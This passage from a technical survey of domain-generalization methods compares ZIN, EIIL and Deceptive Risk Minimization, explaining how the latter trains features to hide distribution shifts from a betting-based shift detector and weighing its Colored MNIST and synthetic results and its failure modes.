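Here $\rho$ is the rule for dividing the data, and $R_k$ is the loss in inferred environment $k$. The bracket measures how much the loss in that environment would fall if it had its own classifier $w_k$. Dividing by date can make the background look unstable only if the relation between background and bird changes over time, whereas EIIL can use the labels to make almost any imperfect cue look unstable. Lin and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions on $Z$ in their setting, and report accuracy comparable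 to that of IRM with the true environments.

This restriction also limits what ZIN can find. If the background matches the bird 95% of the time on every date and at every location, no division by date or location penalizes the background.

### The order of the data

*Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) also does without environment labels, but it assumes that the training examples remain in the order they were collected. The network learns features that make this sequence look independent and identically distributed, and so, in Majumdar's terms, deceives a detector of distribution shifts. The rationale is that features that hide the shifts seen in training should also be stable in new environments.

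The detector processes the features one at a time. It measures how far each example is from its nearest neighbour among the examples so far, then ranks that distance against those of the earlier examples to get a number between 0 and 1. If the distribution doesn't change, these numbers are independent and evenly spread. The detector places imaginary bets against that pattern, and its capital can grow quickly if the distribution does change. Training minimizes the label loss plus $\lambda$ times the average capital, using smooth approximations to the ranking and nearest-neighbour steps so that gradients can pass through them.

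The method can compare all the examples or only those with the same label, a choice similar to that between marginal and class-conditional matching. Majumdar tested the within-class version on a Colored MNIST sequence in which colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in the first half and 60% in the second. As in the standard version, only a within-class comparison can detect the change in colour alone. The method performed about as well as IRM without information about where the change occurred.

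This test was easier than the standard one in one respect, because a model could use shape instead of colour without raising its training error. Colour and shape each predicted the correct label for 75% of the images, averaged over the sequence. ERM still relied on colour and failed on the test images.

Another experiment used two numerical inputs and let the spurious association weaken gradually, a case with no natural environments for IRM to use. In the main results, the method came close to the 75% accuracy that the core feature allows. But in a separate check with five random seeds, the main settings gave only 63%. Test accuracy ranged from 56% to 72% across penalty weights and from 53% to 68% across sequence lengths. These ranges are hard to reconcile with Majumdar's description of the method as relatively insensitive to both.

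Majumdar concedes three ways in which the method can fail:

- **The training data may not vary in the ways that matter.** A robot that has seen tables vary only in blue and green may still depend on red. A network can also hide a small colour change with a rule that fits the training colours and breaks on new ones, much like the colour codes that Galstyan and colleagues found.
- **The detector may be too weak.** Features can hide a shift from one detector that another would notice.
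- **Hiding the shift may be impossible even though a stable prediction rule exists.** Majumdar regards IRM as the better tool in such cases.

An attribute that never shifts falls under the first of these. Suppose a reserve contributes photographs throughout a season, with equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, and the background always has a 95% chance of matching the bird. If the photographs are independent, a feature that records only the background is independent and identically distributed, both overall and within each class. The detector's limit on false alarms therefore makes it unlikely to flag the background. With an alarm threshold of $1/\alpha$, the probability of an alarm on such a sequence is at most $\alpha$, so a threshold of 20 gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time.

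The same holds for the bill, and for the bill and background together. Apart from the effects of smoothing, the expected penalty is the same for all of them, and the label loss determines which cues the network uses, as in ERM. A stronger detector would not help, because there is no shift to detect. Majumdar recommends collecting training data that vary in as many relevant ways as possible, even if the changes are smaller than those expected later. For the birds, this would mean photographing more waterbirds over land and landbirds over water during part of the season, so that the background's relation to the label changes within the training sequence.
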